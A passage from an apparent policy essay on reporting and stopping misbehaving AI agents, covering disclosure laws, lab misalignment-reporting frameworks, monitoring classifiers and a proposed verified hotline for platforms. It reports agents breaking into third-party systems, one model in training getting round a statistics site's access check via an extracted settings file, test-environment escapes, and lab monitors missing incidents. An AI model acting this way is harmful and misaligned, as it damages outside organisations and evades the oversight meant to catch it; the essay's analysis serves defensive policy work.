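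The Digital Services Act also protects the customer by normally requiring a host to give reasons when it removes material or suspends an account. A lab that suspends an agent at a third party's request has no equivalent procedure to follow.

### The case for mandatory duties, and the case against

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that under the voluntary system, as Arnold and Llerena point out, a lab that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic have had months of hostile coverage for incidents they disclosed, while a competitor that has not searched its own records has had none. A legal duty to report would apply to every lab and would make their response times more consistent. Anthropic sent its notices much sooner after finding its break-ins than OpenAI did in the Medicare case, and no AI law clearly required either company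 to hurry.

Arnold and Llerena also object that under the state laws a lab must file a report only once it knows that its model was deceptive or that the risk of catastrophe has increased, even though governments need reports to find out such things. They want labs to report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is harmed.

Opponents worry about cost and conflicting rules. Jacobs reports that the Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group, thought SB 53 could discourage startups, and that Senator Ted Cruz called a patchwork of state standards "cataclysmic". The concern about cost seems exaggerated, since SB 53 covers only models trained with enormous amounts of computing power. The concern about conflicting rules is more justified, because a lab may soon have to report one incident to authorities in Brussels and three states on different timetables. The shared American definition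 makes such reporting easier, and New York can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own.

Reporting can also slow the effort to stop an agent, because in the first hours the people who understand the incident best are the ones shutting it down. Filling in forms for four authorities would take them away from that work. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this problem and suggest a simple notice first, then a full report once the incident is over. The EU already allows an incomplete initial report for high-risk systems, according to Latham & Watkins.

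A more serious problem is that labs can report only what they have noticed. A 72-hour deadline would not have started until OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in. A strict reporting duty could even encourage a lab to look less carefully, because it doesn't have to report an incident it never discovers. The annual independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may reduce this risk, if auditors check how a lab monitors its internal agents.

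OpenAI has asked California to go further. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require labs to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the one on Services Australia. It would address the longest part of the delay in the Medicare case, but the published proposal does not mention a duty to tell the third party.

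## Proposals for a direct line between platforms and labs

Labs have responded to the incidents of summer 2026 by publishing more about their agents' misbehaviour, monitoring their own tests more closely and promising to share more with one another. None of these measures gives an affected organisation a staffed line to call about an agent in its systems. No such line was publicly known by the autumn, although a lab may have opened one later in the year or given private numbers to large customers.

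Other industries already run direct lines for urgent reports, and labs could copy them. The main difficulty is deciding which reports to believe, because a line that can get an agent stopped within minutes can also be used to cut off an innocent customer.

### What labs, industry bodies and governments have set up

OpenAI promised a disclosure framework in early September, after Reuters revealed that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks about the agents on DseWiki (The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). OpenAI said it had stayed silent because the wiki activity was not a security incident (CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*).

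On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour. Any OpenAI employee can flag a case in which a model acted against its instructions, goals or safety limits, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to investigate and publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify somebody outside the company, have no fixed timetable.

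An affected organisation's case is therefore likely to go into the only track without a deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone into that track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment informs the public and has no channel for urgent reports. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, describes it as a way for users to report misalignment, but according to both Gulf News and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI's own employees flag the cases.

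The framework has still made OpenAI more open. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and said it would publish cases before it had fully explained or fixed them (The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*). It released six reports with the framework and more in October. In one October case, a model in training obtained hospital bed figures that a government statistics site had blocked it from accessing, by extracting a settings file from the server and getting round the site's access check (日本時事新聞's *OpenAIの学習中AI、政府統計サイトの認可を破りデータ取得 試験用の暗号資産も無断使用* (2026)). Anyone who runs a similar site can use such a report to check for the same weakness.

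The industry has generally been slow to disclose incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* cites the security firm Manifold, which counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days, and the exact model and version were disclosed for only 12 percent of the incidents. Manifold sells AI security, so it has an interest in the subject, but the delay fits the cases at Services Australia and Anthropic.

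Anthropic concentrated on stopping its own agents sooner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a new classifier that watches the company's internal tests as they run. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the harness carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run a similar monitor, keep tests offline by default and state in each prompt which targets are allowed. It did not announce a contact for organisations that such tests might affect.

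Several industry projects aim to share information between companies. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The Open Secure AI Alliance, led by Nvidia, plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange for intelligence about attacks by agents (Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026)). In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter calling for joint defence against AI-related cyber threats (Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action* (2026)). These efforts could help security teams recognise future attacks, but none of them offers to stop an attack in progress. A hotline opened in September,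 but it encourages AI agents to report one another (Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026)).

Governments' proposals mostly concern larger emergencies. In July, US lawmakers from both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to create a single access point for shutting down their AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026). A platform needs a way to stop one agent rather than a whole service. OpenAI is working on ways to report safety and security incidents to the US government (The Indian Express), which would help officials more than victims.

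In September the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. It connects governments, so a company would first have to persuade its own government to use it. It might still help in a case like CyberCartel, where the security firm Straiker had trouble reaching the Chinese lab Moonshot.

### Urgent lines in other industries

The closest precedent comes from domain registrars, the companies that sell website names. Since 2013, ICANN, which coordinates those names, has required registrars to monitor a phone number and an email address around the clock for reports of illegal activity from police and similar authorities. Someone with the power to act must review a well-founded report within 24 hours. A lab would need to be faster, but the rule shows that an industry with many small firms and low prices can keep such a line open. Reserving the line for public authorities also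 keeps the number of callers manageable.

Detailed reports work much better than vague ones. In a 2011 experiment, Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore sent notices about websites that were spreading malware. Within a day, 32 percent of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13 percent of those with no notice. Notices with minimal detail worked roughly as well as none. Even with detailed notices, more than a third of the sites were still infected after 16 days, so a lab would need staff whose job is to respond if it wants to do better.

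Most countries also have a national incident response team, which helps organisations under attack and knows whom to call at other companies. A team like this could vouch for a small library that no lab has heard of, but it may be less useful for relaying the report. In 2016, Frank Li and colleagues compared ways of warning network operators about security flaws and found that detailed messages sent directly to the operators worked best. These messages prompted an additional 11 percent of contacts to fix the flaw, though most still did nothing.

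The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model for deciding whose reports get priority. National regulators can name expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", and online platforms must handle their reports of illegal content first. A flagger that sends too many inaccurate reports can lose its status, which gives it a reason to check them before sending. There is still little public evidence on how much faster the system works.

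Older complaint systems show why that matters. In a 2016 study of copyright complaints, Jennifer Urban and colleagues found that nearly 30 percent of the removal requests they examined were of questionable validity. Restricting a line to official callers would not stop all false requests. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' data to hackers who posed as police officers with an emergency request. Some of the requests came from real police email accounts the hackers had broken into.

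### How a line could work

A lab could avoid many of the identity checks during an emergency by registering organisations in advance. Each platform would prove that it controls its web domain, for example by placing a code from the lab in the domain's settings. It would also register a phone number and name the people who may call. When somebody calls, the lab would call back on the registered number, so that a stolen email account would not be enough to impersonate the platform. An unregistered organisation could ask its national response team to confirm its identity.

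Researchers and other third parties should also be able to report misbehaving agents, but the lab should normally ask the site's owner whether the activity is an authorised security test before stopping the agent.

The caller would then provide a minimum set of evidence:

- the start and end of the activity in UTC, and whether it is still going on;
- the domain or machine under attack;
- several exact pieces of text that the agent wrote or read, such as a command, a file name or a username it tried;
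- a statement that the owner has not authorised the activity;
- what the agent has done so far, and what it could reach next.

This should fit on one page, without the platform's customer data. The platform can add stolen credentials once it has revoked them.

If the lab finds a matching session, it still has to check its own records for the alleged commands or password attempts, because a match on text that the agent read shows only that the agent visited the site. This check can expose a dishonest shop that put a distinctive sentence on its own page, waited for a rival's shopping agent to read it, and then reported an attack.

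Once the evidence looks sound, the lab should start with a temporary hold that blocks the session or access key for, say, an hour and then ends automatically unless an analyst extends it. The hold interrupts the attack and gives the lab time to decide whether a ban is justified. OpenAI's automatic monitoring of customers' agents already works similarly. The company's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the monitor can stop a conversation when it identifies a potential problem, but that a flag does not establish that the customer broke any rules.

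A hold could do damage if the agent is halfway through moving a customer's files or is running part of a hospital's booking system. The lab should therefore choose the narrowest hold that will work. Stopping one session may be enough if the operator was careless, but the lab may have to block the account if the operator immediately starts another session.

The lab should copy the relevant logs before it starts the hold and keep them even if the report turns out to be wrong, since the customer may need them for an appeal. A platform that quickly deletes an agent's posts should also keep copies, because evidence about an incident can be lost. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone*, an opinion column, points out that an agent may have acted on instructions hidden in an outside web page that later changes or disappears.

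The caller also needs an answer, even if the lab cannot name the customer. The lab could say that it has found and held the agent, that it has searched and found no match, or that it cannot tell because it kept no suitable logs. The second answer lets the platform move on to another lab. A criminal could use these replies to learn whether a lab had noticed him, which is another reason to give them only to verified callers.

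The customer running the agent must be able to appeal a hold. The lab should tell the customer about the hold immediately, describe the activity without revealing the platform's security details, and have a second person review any objection within hours. The first message could use existing technology, since OpenAI can already send an automatic alert about an agent to the customer's system, which then collects the details. There is no equivalent alert for the organisation that the agent is affecting.

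### The problem of false reports

Suppose a lab opens its line to everybody and receives 1,000 requests to stop an agent, of which 20 are genuine. The other 980 come from people who blame the wrong lab, misunderstand harmless traffic or want to hurt a competitor. The lab checks each request and approves 95 percent of the genuine ones and only 5 percent of the false ones.

The lab would correctly hold 19 agents (0.95 × 20) and wrongly hold 49 (0.05 × 980). Only 28 percent of its holds would be right, even though its checks are right 95 percent of the time, because false requests outnumber genuine ones by 49 to one.

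If verification of callers means that half of the 1,000 requests are genuine, the same checks produce 475 right holds and 25 wrong ones. Keeping the total at 1,000 implies 480 extra attacks, which verification would not cause. It would more plausibly remove false requests, so the table also includes a case in which the number of genuine requests stays at 20.

| Who can call | Genuine requests | False requests | Right holds | Wrong holds | Share of holds that are right |
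|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anyone | 20 | 980 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Verified callers, 1,000 requests | 500 | 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| Verified callers, 20 genuine requests | 20 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 95% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for agents. They show that a lab can gain more from controlling who calls than from improving checks that are already good. To get the same 95 percent with an open line, the lab would have to cut the share of false requests it approves from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

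The calculation also supports placing a hold before a ban. If each of the 49 wrong holds lasts an hour, the customers lose 49 hours of service in total. If the lab bans them straight away and takes three days to hear each appeal, they lose 3,528 hours. An analyst can use the hour to check again. If this second check is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, the lab will ban about 18 of the 19 guilty accounts and two or three of the 49 innocent ones. The mistakes may be related, since a convincing forgery could pass both checks, so the analyst should rely on the lab's own logs rather than reread the caller's evidence.

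Verification can delay genuine requests, a drawback the table leaves out. A shop or volunteer project that has never registered may have a real intruder but no quick way to prove its own identity. Its request should go to a person for a slower check instead of to a general mailbox.

### Passing a report from one lab to another

A hold by one lab may not stop an agent that uses several providers' models, and the first lab to find the agent is better placed than the platform to alert the others.

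Suppose a verified platform reports an agent to company B, which finds the session and places a hold. B would send companies A and C a short referral containing the platform's domain, the times and a few exact phrases from the platform's evidence, but not the customer's name or prompts. A and C would each search their own logs, decide whether to place a hold and reply to the platform under the same case number. Hosting companies that run open-weight models for customers could also receive the referral, but it would not reach a model running on the operator's own computer.

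A good referral could make a large difference because every lab has to find the agent. If it raised each lab's chance of stopping the agent from the 70 percent in the matplotlib example to 90 percent, the chance that all three succeed would rise from about 34 percent to about 73 percent.

Technology companies have done something similar to protect children. Through Lantern, a programme that an industry group launched in 2023, they share signals about accounts that break their rules on child sexual exploitation, and each company reviews the signals itself. During the pilot, Meta used links shared by the file-hosting company Mega to remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts. These cases show that rivals can act on one another's evidence, although they did not require an answer within minutes.

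The Frontier Model Forum could host such a system, because its members have already agreed to share information. But it began with four American companies and later added Amazon and Meta, so a referral to Moonshot would need another route. The Shared AI Findings Exchange might reach more makers of open-weight models if its plans go ahead.

Privacy is one objection. Customers do not expect one AI company to discuss them with another, and even confirming a match would reveal that somebody uses both services. Labs can reduce this problem by passing on only what the platform saw, and by answering the platform rather than each other. They would still be searching customers' sessions based on an outsider's evidence, so referrals should cover only serious activity, such as a break-in, and a narrow period of time.

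Competition law is a more immediate worry for the labs. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that a lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, so lawyers may be nervous about any new cooperation. But telling a rival that an agent is attacking a website is very different from agreeing how fast to develop models. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

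The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, may also help because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety thinks this could work as a limited exemption from competition law, though the document does not clearly grant one. The accord is voluntary, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, so the companies could use their meetings to agree on a common referral form or never discuss one.

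Referrals could also become a shared blacklist. A small company that makes a harness could lose access to every major model because of one mistaken report, and some of the labs would be its competitors. Each lab should therefore look for evidence in its own logs before it imposes a hold, and withdraw its referral if an appeal succeeds. Labs should also refuse to take up commercial disputes like Amazon's with Perplexity.

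### Spending the money on defences and monitoring instead

Critics could reasonably argue that platforms should spend their money on their own defences, and that labs should spend theirs on monitoring their own agents. Hugging Face needed no help from OpenAI to remove its intruders, and Services Australia could not have called a lab about an intruder it had not noticed. Better logs and faster alerts also protect a platform against human criminals and agents running on open-weight models, whereas a direct line to a lab helps only with agents the lab can stop.

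Monitoring can also act earlier than a phone call. Anthropic's new classifier is supposed to block an agent before it accesses an outside system, while a victim can call only after something has happened. A lab with limited staff would probably prevent more harm by improving such monitoring than by staffing a phone line.

But labs' monitoring has often failed. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught its models' break-ins. Anthropic concedes that it generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, after the tests had finished. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic warned that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance. OpenAI tells customers that its monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

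Outsiders have sometimes noticed incidents that the labs missed or had not disclosed. The moderators of DseWiki were deleting agents' pages in June, and CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public. An outside report is most valuable when the lab's monitor has failed, because it draws on separate records.

A line need not take much money from either alternative. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness. If each costs a lab $300,000 a year, the desk costs $1.5 million a year, about what OpenAI spends in three days on reviewing its agents' past activity. The staff would also need search tools and engineers on call, but OpenAI is already building tools to find and halt its own tests, and labs already search customers' accounts when they investigate abuse. Several labs could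 share the desk that verifies callers, and the same analysts could follow up the labs' internal alerts between calls.
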